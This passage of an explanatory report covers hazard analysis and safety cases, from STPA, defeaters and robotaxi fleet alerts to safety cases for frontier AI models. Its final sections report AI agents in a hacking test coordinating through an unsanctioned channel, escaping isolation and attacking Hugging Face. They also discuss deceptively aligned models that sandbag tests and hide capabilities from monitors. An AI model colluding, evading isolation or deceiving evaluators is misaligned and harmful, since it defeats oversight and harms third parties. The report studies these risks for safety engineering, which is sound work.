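| Not given | The operator doesn't answer a car that is blocking a fire engine |
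| Given | The operator tells a car to cross a dark junction while cross traffic isn't stopping |
| Wrong time | The answer arrives minutes late, after a pedestrian has stepped in front of the car |
| Wrong duration | Permission to cross dark junctions stays in force after police begin directing traffic |

The last row applies only if the operator can give a standing permission. A single "go" has no duration.

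The next step is to explain each entry. An operator might not answer the car blocking the fire engine because there are too many requests, or because the screen lists requests in order of arrival and doesn't show which car is in the way. The operator might also answer correctly, but with no effect because the message never arrives or another stopped robotaxi is in front. Pimentel and Guska's own scenarios include overloaded operators, wireless outages, slow communication and immobilised vehicles.

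Some of these scenarios would also appear in an FMEA of the car, but others probably would not:

| Scenario | What an FMEA of the car's parts would show |
|---|---|
| The car's modems lose power | Loss of contact |
| The mobile network goes down | Nothing, unless the analysis includes the network |
| Every car asks for help at once | Nothing, because no part has failed |
| Operators answer in order while one car traps ten others | Nothing, because no part has failed |
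| One power cut darkens the signals and weakens the network | At best two separate rows, with no link between them |

Even if an analyst added the network to the FMEA and included a row for "answer arrives late", that row would record the effect on only one car. The problem in an outage is that hundreds of answers are late for the same reason.

The study shows how to use STPA but doesn't test it. Pimentel and Guska knew what had happened in San Francisco, so it is no surprise that their scenarios include it. They also say the event included a wireless disruption, which Waymo's account doesn't mention.

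Pimentel and Guska's proposed remedy would need its own analysis. In their model, cars negotiate over a wireless network to decide which moves first. If the power cut takes down the network, the cars may lose this remedy as well as their remote operators. Pimentel and Guska call for fallback rules when an expected reply doesn't arrive, and those rules may be the most important part of the design.

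### A blind test and a student experiment

EPRI gave STPA a harder test, using an incident at a nuclear plant. The plant had an emergency pump, driven by a steam turbine, that injects water into the reactor after an accident. Operators started the pump for a routine test, and it switched itself off. They tried two or three times with the same result.

Steam leaking past a closed valve had kept the turbine turning at about 700 revolutions per minute (rpm). To protect the turbine from this kind of leak, the software shut off the steam if the turbine reached 1,000 rpm before a start signal arrived. The signal came only after the steam valve had opened by 17%. A turbine starting from rest could not reach 1,000 rpm before then, but this one was already turning and did, so the software cut off the steam just when the operators wanted the pump to run. They couldn't see why, because the control room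 showed the flow of water but not the turbine's speed.

Apart from the leaking valve, everything worked as designed. A protection for the turbine had disabled a protection for the reactor.

EPRI gave two MIT researchers a diagram of the system without telling them what had happened. One of the researchers was John Thomas, co-author of the STPA handbook. About three days later, they sent back a list of ways the system could misbehave, which included the cause of the incident.

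This is good evidence that STPA can reveal this kind of hazard from a design drawing, but weaker evidence that STPA is better than other methods. Geddes said that neither an FMEA nor a fault tree would have revealed the cause, but testing this would have required EPRI to give the same diagram to equally skilled teams using those methods. The test also involved one incident and a leading expert in STPA. He and his colleague produced a longer list than EPRI needed. A method that generates many scenarios has more chances to include the right one, so a fair comparison would also count the unhelpful scenarios.

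In a comparison using beginners, Gleirscher and Carlan taught fault trees, FMEA and STPA to 18 master's students in six groups of three. The groups analysed an anti-lock braking system, an aircraft collision avoidance system and a train door controller. Gleirscher and Carlan left the results for a separate publication.

An experiment of this size can detect only a large difference between methods. If two methods were equally good and each of the six groups' results favoured one of them, all six would favour the same method about 3% of the time. At least five would do so about 22% of the time, so a five-to-one result would be weak evidence that one method is better. Beginners' results may also depend more on how easy a method is to learn than on how well an experienced engineer could use it.

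### Objections to STPA

#### Effort

For the emergency pump, EPRI's analysts considered five conditions: the state of the plant, the valve's position, the turbine's speed, the flow of water and the start signal. With two or three possible values for each, this makes:

**2 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 108 combinations**

That covers only one command and one way for it to be unsafe. John Stetkar, a member of the NRC's advisory committee, called STPA "nothing more than a truth table" and warned that anyone facing a huge table would lose interest by row 38.

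Thomas replied that the table is only half the method, and that engineers can merge rows when the difference between them doesn't affect the answer. Merging reduced this table to about seven rows. He had also worked with a nuclear engineer who went through 200 rows in two days and enjoyed it because he always knew what to do next.

Merging rows has its own risk. One row combined a turbine running too slowly with too much water flowing. Geddes thought this combination was impossible, but Thomas told him to keep the row because valves leak and equipment breaks. An engineer in a hurry might have assumed the combination was impossible and removed the row, even though the analysis was supposed to test that assumption.

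#### No probabilities

STPA doesn't assign likelihoods to scenarios, so its results alone can't show that a design meets a target such as one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Analysts can rank scenarios by the losses they lead to, but a rare scenario may then rank as high as one that happens weekly.

For some hazards, a failure rate would mean little. The emergency pump's logic stopped the pump every time the turbine was already rolling, rather than failing at random. The useful number would be how often the steam valve leaks enough to set the turbine rolling, and an engineer would know to look for it only after finding the scenario.

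#### Dependence on the analyst

Stetkar also pointed out that a person still has to decide whether each combination is hazardous. Thomas agreed, but argued that STPA gives that person more guidance than a fault tree, which gives the analyst little help in deciding what to put in the next box.

STPA's guidance has had gaps too. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) sets out a more formal way to write causal scenarios, partly because newcomers may get stuck at that step and partly to help reviewers check for missing scenarios. This should make the results depend less on who does the analysis, although two analysts could still start from different control structures.

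#### No proof of completeness

The handbook describes the four types of unsafe control action as "provably complete", meaning that any unsafe command will fit one of them. An analyst can still miss individual commands, contexts or causes.

The handbook also acknowledges that a control structure doesn't usually show which parts are close together or how a fire might spread. This is a serious gap for connected hazards. An STPA of the Nimrod might have revealed that crews used the hot duct throughout the flight, but a diagram of commands and feedback would not show that leaked fuel could reach it.

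### Language models as aids to hazard analysis

A language model can fill in hundreds of rows in minutes, so the boredom Stetkar worried about is less of an obstacle. It can also suggest deviations for a HAZOP or causes for an unsafe control action. Engineers then have to check the suggestions, which may take longer than expected. If a model proposes 400 scenarios, each takes six minutes to check and 5% are useful (all invented figures), the team spends 40 hours to gain 20 scenarios. That could be well worth the time for a reactor but not for a door sensor.

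EPRI's blind test is a good template for testing such tools, but it is harder to keep the test blind because accident reports are public and a language model may have been trained on them. A model that lists a shorted backplane may have derived it from the diagram or may be repeating a transcript. Testers can reduce this problem by using unpublished incidents or by adding a new hazard to an existing design. They should also count false alarms and the hours engineers spend checking the results.

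Combining hazard lists from several models may help less than the number of models suggests, because even different models make many of the same errors. For now, it is safer for engineers to write their own list before they see the model's, so that its omissions don't influence what they include.

### Which methods to combine

EPRI concluded that no single method was enough and suggested combining STPA with fault trees. The analyst first uses a fault tree to trace a plant accident back to the equipment that could cause it, and to identify which behaviours of the digital controls would be dangerous. Those behaviours become the losses for an STPA of the controls. The analyst then adds any new hazards found by the STPA to the fault tree.

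Williams and Clark (2019) show what this can add in *Using Systems Theoretic Perspectives for Risk-Informed Cyber Hazard Analysis*. They work at Sandia National Laboratories, which developed a combined method through EPRI-sponsored research. They analysed an invented but realistic system that pumps water to a reactor's two steam generators, with the loss of both generators as the top event.

| Contents of the cut set | Number of cut sets |
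|---|---|
| Hardware failures only | 36 |
| Hardware failures and unsafe control actions | 120 |
| Unsafe control actions only | 100 |
| **Total** | **256** |

An ordinary fault tree gave only the first 36 combinations. The increase to 256 may come from only about ten new causes of failure for each generator. Six hardware causes per generator would give 6 × 6 = 36 combinations, and adding ten unsafe control actions from STPA to each would give 16 × 16 = 256. Williams and Clark also found that eight of the system's 18 digital components played no part in losing both generators, so engineers could concentrate on the other ten. They didn't estimate the probability of any combination.

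Guidance from NEI, the US nuclear industry's trade association, similarly combines STPA with probabilistic risk assessment to control systematic failures in digital safety systems, including common-cause failures.

Dennis Bley, another member of the NRC's committee, warned against giving each method to a separate team. A fault tree specialist and an STPA specialist could each do good work and still miss a hazard that can be found only by combining their analyses. He wanted one analyst, or one closely connected team, to understand the whole system.

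For a robotaxi fleet, STPA is the best place to start, because many of the worst scenarios involve people, software and queues and occur without anything breaking. The team should add a fault tree to find single failures that defeat several protections, and to estimate probabilities where good failure rates exist. A short FMEA can then focus on the parts in the smallest cut sets.

For a battery or an equipment bay, physical closeness matters more, so zonal analysis and FMEA should come first. STPA is still useful for the charger, the protective switches and the crew's response. HAZOP suits either system if operators and maintenance staff can take part, since they are most likely to know that a valve leaks or that a technician might drop a screw.

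## Challenging the argument and checking it in service

A team can find every important hazard and still write a weak argument about them. A *defeater* is a stated reason why a claim in a safety case, or the step from evidence to claim, may be wrong. It often starts as a vague doubt, such as "there's something missing here", which someone must dismiss or turn into a specific objection. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) compares a defeater for an argument to a hazard for a system.

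Defeaters can attack three parts of an argument, and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) gives the usual names:

- A **rebutting** defeater attacks the claim, with a reason to think it is false.
- An **undermining** defeater attacks the evidence, with a reason to think it is unreliable.
- An **undercutting** defeater attacks the step between them. The evidence may be sound, but the claim doesn't follow from it.

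The type of defeater affects the remedy. Better records may resolve an undermining defeater, but more evidence of the same kind will not resolve an undercutting one.

### Defeaters for a car that stops

Suppose a robotaxi company argues that when a car loses a sensor, the vehicle stops, so the failure is harmless. Its evidence is 5,000 test stops without an injury. A reviewer raises five defeaters (the company and its findings are invented):

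| Defeater | What it attacks | What the company finds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stopped car could block an ambulance | Claim | This has happened twice in service | Sustained |
| The test log may omit stops that a safety driver cut short | Evidence | The raw data include 40 such stops, all without injury | Refuted |
| Engineers triggered the test stops at random, but real stops cluster in emergencies | Step | Nobody has tested a stop in an emergency | Sustained |
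| A car behind could hit the stopped car | Claim | The service uses only slow streets, where the estimated harm is small | Accepted as remaining doubt |
| A network failure could stop the car and also block its call for help | Step | Nobody has investigated | Open |

When the company sustains a defeater, it has to change the argument and possibly the car. It might program the car to clear the lane when it detects a siren, and claim only that a stop does little harm if the car can still move. The company will then need to look for defeaters to that narrower claim. To address the third defeater, it needs to test stops in emergencies rather than additional random ones.

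Accepting a defeater as remaining doubt is the easiest result to abuse. Bloomfield and colleagues allow it only if the flaw is suitably insignificant, which is a matter of judgement. The Nimrod team, for example, graded its duct fire "Tolerable". In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a standard record for each defeater. It includes the reason for dismissing it, the remaining risk, any monitoring, and the events that should reopen the question. They based the record on 46 papers and tried it on two systems, but haven't yet studied whether it helps users.

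The open defeater has the largest effect on the safety case. Under Bloomfield and colleagues' rules, an uninvestigated doubt makes the part it points to "unsupported", and that status spreads up to the top claim. The company therefore can't call its case complete until someone investigates the network. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) proposes a systematic way to rank open defeaters so that a team deals with the most significant ones first.

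### Eliminative argumentation and Assurance 2.0

In eliminative argumentation, the analyst starts from the claim that the system is unsafe and tries to refute every reason it could be true. The idea goes back to Francis Bacon, who proposed in 1620 that scientists could establish a theory this way. *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) defines confidence as the absence of doubt, so confidence grows as the analyst eliminates doubts.

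Bloomfield and colleagues illustrate the method with a newly installed electric light. An electrician who wants to show that the light is OK can rule out three faults: a bad bulb, a bad switch and bad wiring. This shows that the light is OK only if no other faults are possible.

In a longer version of the example, a reviewer objects that all three parts might work now but fail soon. The electrician replies that the bulb is a long-life LED. That answers the objection for the bulb, but nobody has examined how long the switch and wiring will last, so the top claim is still unsupported. The best response is to revise the claim to include how long the light should keep working.

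If a redundant system is safe when either of its two channels works, an engineer focused on failures might argue only about what happens when one has failed. Bloomfield and colleagues add the case where both work, because the channels might interfere with each other.

Assurance 2.0 is a method for building safety cases that uses both kinds of argument. The main argument is normally positive, and defeaters challenge it. *Assurance 2.0 in a Nutshell* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the method's aim as "indefeasible confidence". Rushby explains that confidence is indefeasible when the analysts have considered everything that could go wrong so thoroughly that no new information would change their assessment. Nobody can prove they have reached this point, but the standard is useful because a reviewer can challenge the case with any plausible information the analysts haven't considered.

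The method has two limitations that matter for connected hazards. Bloomfield and colleagues explain how to record and assess defeaters, but leave the systematic search for them to a separate document. Their software also treats each step of an argument as sound unless someone attaches a defeater, so a case that nobody has seriously challenged can have the same status as one that has survived a hard review. To tell them apart, an assessor should ask to see the refuted defeaters, which the software can keep as a commentary.

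### Doubt about the argument itself

A safety case may include a very small probability of an accident, but that figure applies only if the argument behind it is right. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg set out a formula for including the chance that it is wrong in *Probing the Improbable* (2010):

**P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)**

X is the accident, and A means the argument is sound. P(X|A) is the figure in the safety case, and P(X|not A) is the probability of the accident if the argument is wrong.

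Suppose a company claims that a serious accident will happen on 1 trip in 10 million. There is a 1% chance that one of its assumptions is wrong, and if so, the risk is 1 in 10,000. The overall probability is:

(0.0000001 × 0.99) + (0.0001 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0000011

That is about 1.1 in a million, or eleven times the company's figure. About 90% of the risk comes from the 1% chance that the assumption is wrong.

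Even if the company redesigned the car so that the first risk fell to zero, the total risk would still be 1 in a million. To bring the total down to twice the original claim, the company would have to reduce the chance of a wrong assumption to about 1 in 1,000, or make the car safe enough that a wrong assumption raised the risk only to about 1 in 100,000. The second option may be easier, because a fallback that works even when the assumption is false doesn't require anyone to be certain that the assumption is true.

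### The dispute over putting numbers on confidence

The formula needs a value for P(A), and engineers disagree about whether anyone can supply a trustworthy one.

Rushby makes a case for trying. He uses a version of the same formula in which a "fault" includes wrong requirements and wrong assumptions as well as software bugs. A system with no faults can't fail, by definition, so one term disappears:

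**P(failure) = P(failure | faulty) × P(faulty)**

Accepting some confidence that a system has no faults can save a lot of testing. Early nuclear regulators seemed to assume that a protection system was faulty, and required tests to show that it would fail less than once in 1,000 demands. If they had accepted 90% confidence that the system had no faults, tests showing that it would fail less than once in 100 demands would have been enough to reach the same figure.

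The formula also helps identify claims that nobody could support. Rushby finds no credible values to put in it that would give the one-in-a-billion failure rate associated with catastrophic failures in aviation. He suggests asking instead whether a type of aircraft will complete its service life without such a failure. If there is a 90% chance that the design has no relevant faults, the chance of no such failure is at least 90%, however many flights the fleet makes. But with those odds, about one in ten types of aircraft would have a relevant fault, so regulators also need evidence from flights, which they can gather in stages. At first they need enough confidence only for the few aircraft that will fly in, say, the next six months, and that experience then supports a larger fleet.

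The 90% is still a judgement. Researchers have proposed many ways to calculate confidence from the structure of a safety argument. Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined twelve of them in a NASA study, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They looked for cases where each technique gave an implausible answer and found them for nine. They couldn't test the other three this way, because the original papers for two had no worked example to build on and the example for the third was unsuitable.

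A common problem was that a calculation could hide missing or contrary evidence. For example, suppose a safety case covers 21 hazards, with complete evidence for 20 and none for the last. A technique that averages confidence across the hazards gives 95%, although the system may be unsafe. Results could also depend on how broadly the analyst defined each hazard. If the analyst split each of the 20 well-supported hazards in two, the average would rise to 98% without any new evidence.

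Supporters had done little to test the techniques. One experiment compared a technique's results with assessments by 31 master's students. The results differed from the students' assessments about as much as the students differed from their own earlier answers. That was encouraging, but the researchers had used the same data to set the technique's parameters and to test it. In a survey about another technique, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments, but Graydon and Holloway point out that the experts had no performance data to base this on.

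Their study is a good reason against approving a system because its calculated confidence exceeds some threshold. It's a weaker objection to the formula from Ord and colleagues, which is a standard rule of probability and can be useful even with rough inputs. An assessor can try 0.1%, 1% and 5% for the chance that an assumption is wrong. If the system looks acceptable only at 0.1%, that assumption needs more work. Leaving doubt out of the calculation amounts to setting P(A) at 100%.

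### Reviews that try to break the argument

Reviewers are more likely to find a defeater if finding one is their job. A company can ask an independent team to write the case against its system, with its own claim and evidence. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the method's manifesto, mentions similar "countercases". For the robotaxi, the claim might be "stopped cars will seriously delay an emergency crew at least once a year". The reviewers would look for evidence in the company's records, and the team that wrote the safety case would have to answer in writing.

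This also reduces confirmation bias, because someone now has a reason to look for unfavourable evidence. The reviewers need direct access to logs and operating staff, since on the Nimrod both reviewing organisations relied on the contractor's presentation. They should report to someone whose bonus doesn't depend on the launch date. They may pad the document with trivial objections, so it's reasonable to require a stated rationale for every defeater, the assumptions behind it and an assessment of how serious it is, as Gohar and colleagues recommend.

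In Hawkins's method, developers stop after adding each level of the argument and look for challenges before they continue. This allows independent review several times during development, while changing the design is still affordable. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes workshops for finding defeaters, another way to involve people who didn't write the argument.

#### Testing with the real cause

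A review of documents can't reveal an effect that nobody has observed, so the company needs tests that start with the real cause of a failure. Boeing's simulator test of MCAS left out the faulty sensor, so it also left out the alerts that the pilots would face.

An engineer could test a robotaxi's fallback by sending the car a command to stop, and it would probably pass. If the engineer instead fills the street with artificial smoke, the car may still stop, but the remote assistant may be unable to see through the car's cameras. Cutting off the mobile network at the test site might show that the car stops correctly but can't report where it is.

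The test should start as early in the chain of causes as the team can safely manage, and continue until the car is back in service or off the road. The team can simulate causes it can't reproduce, such as an earthquake, but it should connect the real equipment to the simulation where possible. Ariane 5's engineers didn't do this with its guidance units.

#### Drills with several failures

Drills can show whether people and equipment cope when several things fail together. Nobody can try every combination, so it makes sense to choose failures that could share a cause. A power cut drill for robotaxis might combine dark traffic signals, a slow mobile network and an approaching fire engine, with a third of the remote assistants unavailable because their office has also lost power. The main measurement would be how long the fire engine takes to get through.

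A drill with 20 cars is too small to create a queue if all 70 assistants are available. The company could limit the drill to one or two assistants, which would keep roughly the same ratio of assistants to cars as in a fleet of 1,000. It could also replay recorded requests to the full team at five times the usual rate.

Drills are much better at finding problems than at proving there are none. After ten successful drills, the 95% upper limit on the chance of failure in the next one is still about 26%, even if all the drills are independent and realistic.

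### Whether people or language models find useful defeaters

Searching for defeaters takes time, and several research groups have tried using language models to do it. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works on using language models for safety arguments, six of them on generating defeaters. They concluded that the studies hadn't shown the models were effective.

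The most common type of test compared a model's output with something people had already written. In one, researchers asked a model for defeaters to 58 propositions about CERN's Large Hadron Collider. Its answers fully matched more than half of the defeaters that people had listed. But the examples in such tests came from papers published before the models' training ended, so a model might have been repeating what it had read. The examples were also small compared with a real safety case.

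This kind of test also gives a model no credit for finding the most useful defeaters, which are the ones people missed. Because the human list is the answer key, the test would count a new defeater as an error or ignore it.

People also disagree about what makes a good defeater. In *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026) reanalysed ratings from a 2024 study in which two reviewers scored 172 defeaters written by GPT-4. The defeaters concerned a car's adaptive cruise control and the collider's protection system. The reviewers gave separate scores for the flaw, its location in the argument and the reason it mattered.

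Rohlinger and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. The values ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. On the reasons given for the cruise control defeaters, the reviewers agreed in 42 of 75 cases, or 56%, when chance alone would have produced about 57%. These values may overstate the disagreement, because both reviewers gave most of these reasons the top score, and kappa can be low then even when people often agree.

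Rohlinger and colleagues then trained software to do the rating. They report good overall accuracy. But on the defeaters that had divided the reviewers, the software gave the top score to about 92% of the flaws and reasons. It agreed poorly with both reviewers, with kappas from −0.09 to 0.34. A company that used it to filter defeaters would probably discard very few.

The ratings also measured how specific and reasonable each defeater was, but not whether engineers had already dealt with the hazard it described. One GPT-4 defeater pointed out that the collider relied entirely on one monitoring system to detect dangerous beam losses. This objection would be much more useful if nobody had noticed that dependence than if the engineers had already analysed it.

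Current models are far more capable than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, and may well produce better defeaters. The evidence about using models as reviewers is even newer. *LLMs as Judges* (2025) found no earlier approach that used them to automate the review of a whole safety case. Graydon and Lehman also ask whether generating defeaters adds anything to ordinary safety analysis, since some published "defeaters" are just failures, such as a loss of power. They suggest comparing the models with simpler aids, such as a checklist of common defeaters.

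A blind test like EPRI's test of STPA would be a better experiment. Researchers could remove one important link from each of several unpublished safety cases, then count how many of the missing links teams find unaided, with a checklist or with a language model. The test would also measure how well people check a model's suggestions, which Graydon and Lehman consider a different task from finding defeaters themselves.

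### Indicators, thresholds and decisions in service

Some defeaters become true only after the system enters service. A company may recruit too few staff for a growing fleet, or a city may change how its traffic signals behave in a power cut. To make its assumption register useful in daily operation, the company needs to give each assumption an indicator, a threshold, and a response decided in advance.

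The formula for doubt shows how much this could help. In the example above, a 1% chance of a false assumption raised the risk to 1.1 in a million. Suppose the system will run for ten years and an indicator would reveal the false assumption within a month. If the company then corrects the problem, the average risk over the ten years falls to about 1.1 in 10 million, close to the original claim. Rushby similarly cites a statistical model in which finding and repairing faults makes an aircraft fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect. Aviation has strong rules for reporting and investigating incidents, and the benefit would be smaller without them.

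Remote assistance for robotaxis is a good example. According to Koopman, an assistant may need tens of seconds or longer just to understand a complicated scene. If a car first waits a minute for someone to become available, it could easily block a lane for two minutes. The safety case might therefore include the assumption that cars rarely wait more than a minute. The thresholds below are illustrative, for the invented fleet of 1,000 cars and 70 assistants from the power cut example:

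| Indicator | Threshold | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for help from the whole fleet | 50 in one minute | No car starts a new trip, and reserve assistants log in |
| Requests that wait more than a minute | 5% over ten minutes | Cars that can still drive pull over and park |
| A stopped car delays an emergency vehicle | One case | The company reopens the claim that stops do little harm |

The number of requests gives an earlier warning than the waiting time. In the power cut, requests jump to about 100 a minute, so the fleet reaches the request threshold within a minute, when fewer than 70 cars have stopped. It takes about six minutes to reach the waiting-time threshold, because a queue has to form first, and by then about 160 cars have stopped. The waiting time is still worth tracking because it can reveal other problems, such as a software fault that keeps assistants from answering.

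A threshold can also be too strict. Suppose 1% of requests normally wait more than a minute because of poor connections, and the fleet sends 200 requests every ten minutes. If these delays are independent, the 5% threshold produces a false alarm about twice a year. A 3% threshold would produce more than two a day, and staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms.

The company should choose its response before the alarm, because choosing well will be harder afterwards. Parking the fleet costs money and attracts attention, and a manager in the middle of an outage may hope that the queue will clear in a few minutes. The duty manager therefore needs written authority to park the cars without asking anyone senior. The indicators should also count events that caused no harm. Koopman argues that "getting lucky doesn't scale", so a potentially severe event is still a safety issue when nobody gets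 hurt.

The plan should also include conditions for returning to normal. Koopman warns that retraining a driving system on a situation it handled badly may not fix the problem. After a serious alarm, the company could restore full service only once the cars pass a test that recreates the original cause, and then use a stricter threshold for the first few weeks.

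## Safety cases for general-purpose AI models

A general-purpose AI model may draft a letter, write software or order supplies for a laboratory, and its developer can't list in advance everything people will do with it. This makes it hard to write a safety case for "a given use" in "a given environment". Most proposed AI safety cases therefore start from a few catastrophes, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon, and give reasons why the model won't cause them.

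Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, date most of the interest in safety cases for general-purpose AI models to 2024. That year the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, made safety cases part of its research agenda. Its researchers have since published sketches and templates that developers could adapt. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

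OpenAI began with two documents similar to safety cases, which it described in April 2025. A Capabilities Report assesses whether a model has crossed a threshold that poses risks, and a Safeguards Report covers the protections against those risks. A model graded too low gets less of the testing that might reveal the mistake, as does a system given too low a severity class.

### The argument from inability

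The simplest argument for a model's safety is that it can't do the dangerous thing, so its failures are tolerable. Someone may trick the model into ignoring its safety training, but this does little harm if the model has no dangerous help to give. The argument has five premises:

1. The developer has identified the dangerous tasks.
2. Tests reveal the most that the model can do on those tasks.
3. The model in use is no more capable than the model in the tests.
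4. Many copies working together can't do what one copy can't.
5. The tests themselves do no serious harm.

Tools and later training can both make premise 3 false. A model that makes mistakes in long calculations may do them perfectly once a customer connects it to a programming tool. A customer may also fine-tune the model (train it further on chosen examples) and so add an ability it lacked during the tests. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI must revise its safety reports if further training changes a model's capabilities or new integrations increase the risk. The requirement helps only with changes that OpenAI knows about.

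Premise 4 can fail even if every test of a single copy is accurate. Suppose a dangerous task has five steps, and an agent (a copy of a model that acts by itself using software tools) has a 10% chance of completing each one. Every agent gets one attempt at each step, and all the attempts are independent. The chance that one agent completes the whole task is 0.1⁵, or 1 in 100,000. Fifty agents working separately have about a 0.05% chance that at least one succeeds. But if they share their results, so that one agent's success at a step lets all the others move on, the chance is:

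(1 − 0.9⁵⁰)⁵ ≈ 0.97

The agents are no more capable than before. A developer who tested them one at a time would correctly measure a success rate of 1 in 100,000, but the group would nearly always succeed.

Shared test infrastructure connects these problems. Developers often run many tests on the same computers, which share services that store files or supply software. A weakness in one service can affect all the tests and may let the agents communicate. The results then no longer show what one agent can do alone, which undermines premise 2, and any harm may spread beyond the test, which undermines premise 5.

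Premise 5 also depends on the conclusion. To show that a model can't do something, testers have to give it a real chance to succeed. The test is harmless if the model lacks the ability, but otherwise it may be the first place where the model does damage, and only the containment around the test can prevent that.

### A test that relied on isolation

In July 2026, OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking abilities that relied on the agents being isolated from each other. Two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research later spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating what had happened. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models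 and data. noze's summary of the findings, *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, puts the number of messages at more than 70,000.

The assumption that failures would be isolated was wrong. One agent misbehaving inside its own test environment normally does little harm, and an analyst could reasonably accept that risk. But multiplying that risk by 1,200 wouldn't give the risk of the whole test, because the agents were acting as a group. Analyzing each agent separately would have missed the group, just as analyzing one robotaxi misses the queue for remote assistance.

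OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the incident showed why the company shouldn't rely only on sandboxes, which are closed environments that restrict what software can reach. OpenAI now has teams of its strongest models try to escape and to communicate with agents they are supposed to be isolated from. Testing the failed premise directly is better than assuming it, but a test with a few agents could still miss a channel that only becomes useful to hundreds of agents.

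### The safety engineers' critique

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York think that AI researchers have borrowed the name of the safety case without enough of the method. Their main complaint is that in much of the AI literature, a developer assesses safety only after finishing a model, and concludes that it's safe to release if tests find no dangerous behaviour. Hawkins calls this "after-the-fact assurance". Feakins and colleagues compare it with aviation, where an aircraft is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and test results are only part of the argument.

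They also object to how some of the arguments are built. In the AI Security Institute's template for an inability argument about cyberattacks, the claim that the system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to connect the two. A reviewer who doubted that the tests were hard enough would find no step in the argument to challenge.

A third objection is that safety cases can't be justified by their record in nuclear power and aviation if they leave out the methods used there. Advocates do cite that record, so the objection is fair, although the record itself is weak support, as Habli has acknowledged elsewhere.

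#### A worked case with two hazards

Feakins and colleagues outline an example of the safety case they want instead. Its top claim is that a frontier AI system (one of the most capable general-purpose models) doesn't lead to catastrophe in its operating context. The case covers two hazards. The model could give users material relevant to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or it could be deceptively aligned, meaning that it appears to share its developer's aims while pursuing different ones. For each hazard, the developer has to show sufficient controls during development, at deployment and afterwards.

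| | Weapons-related output | Deceptive alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Remove weapons information from the training data; train the model to withhold what it still learns | Train the model so that its written reasoning better reflects how it reaches its answers; study its internal workings for signs that it knows it is being tested |
| Deployment and after | Restrict access to verified users; monitor outputs | Use another model to oversee it; monitor for reasoning that doesn't match its behaviour |

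The safety case is an illustration, with "X%" in place of test results. It improves on an inability argument alone because it doesn't depend on a single set of tests at the end. It also makes someone responsible for the remaining risk, and that person might have to accept a side effect of a safeguard. For example, training a model on human ratings can reduce dangerous answers but also make the model more likely to tell users what they want to hear.

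The outline doesn't address a connection between the two branches. A deceptively aligned model might deliberately do badly on tests of weapons knowledge, so a failure in the second branch would make the evidence in the first unreliable. Both branches also rely on monitoring after deployment. An assessor who judged the branches separately could accept each one and still miss a model that hides what it knows from both the tests and the monitors. The developer could reduce this problem by adding a claim, with its own evidence, that the weapons results hold even if the model is trying to score badly.

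#### The case for a narrower approach

The researchers Feakins and colleagues criticise had already discussed some of these points. Clymer and colleagues focused on deployment decisions, and said developers could adapt their framework for deciding whether to continue training. Buhl and colleagues briefly discussed the rest of a system's life. Hilton and colleagues listed open problems and suggested dividing the work, for instance by writing a separate safety case for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training.

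Feakins and colleagues think this division would separate decisions that affect each other. But a developer has to decide whether to start training long before evidence about the finished model exists, so some division is hard to avoid. Someone then has to match the assumptions in each part with guarantees in the others, as with any modular safety case.

Their argument about organisations is stronger. They read Hilton and colleagues as implying that arguments about a company's culture matter only for less capable models, and reply that these arguments may matter more as models become more capable. The Nimrod safety case, for example, failed largely because of how three organisations behaved.

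Ryan Greenblatt, who later helped investigate the Hugging Face incident, makes a more basic criticism. He thinks safety cases have bad "epistemic effects", meaning they make people reason worse, and that developers should focus on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. This disagreement resembles the one between Leveson and Wilkinson, and AI developers have too short a record to settle it.

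### What STPA can add

In a 2025 study, Simon Mylius applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to a scenario from a published sketch of an AI safety case. After deriving a list of unsafe control actions and tracing the causes of some, Mylius concluded that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss, and suggested using it alongside existing methods.

STPA suits AI partly because it needs no failure rates and can include people and deadlines as well as the model. OpenAI's monitoring rules, for example, involve both people and deadlines. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, research teams should pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30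 minutes that the alert is false.

An STPA analyst would ask when the command to pause could be unsafe. The team might not give the command because a real alert resembles earlier false ones, or might give it too late because the two periods together allow an hour. The team might also pause one run while agents that have been communicating with it continue elsewhere, or restart the run before anyone has fixed the cause.

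The analyst still has to know which connections exist. The agents in the July incident used an unsanctioned channel, which wouldn't appear on a diagram of the intended commands and feedback. It would help to also list every service that two agents share and treat each one as a possible channel until tests show otherwise.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

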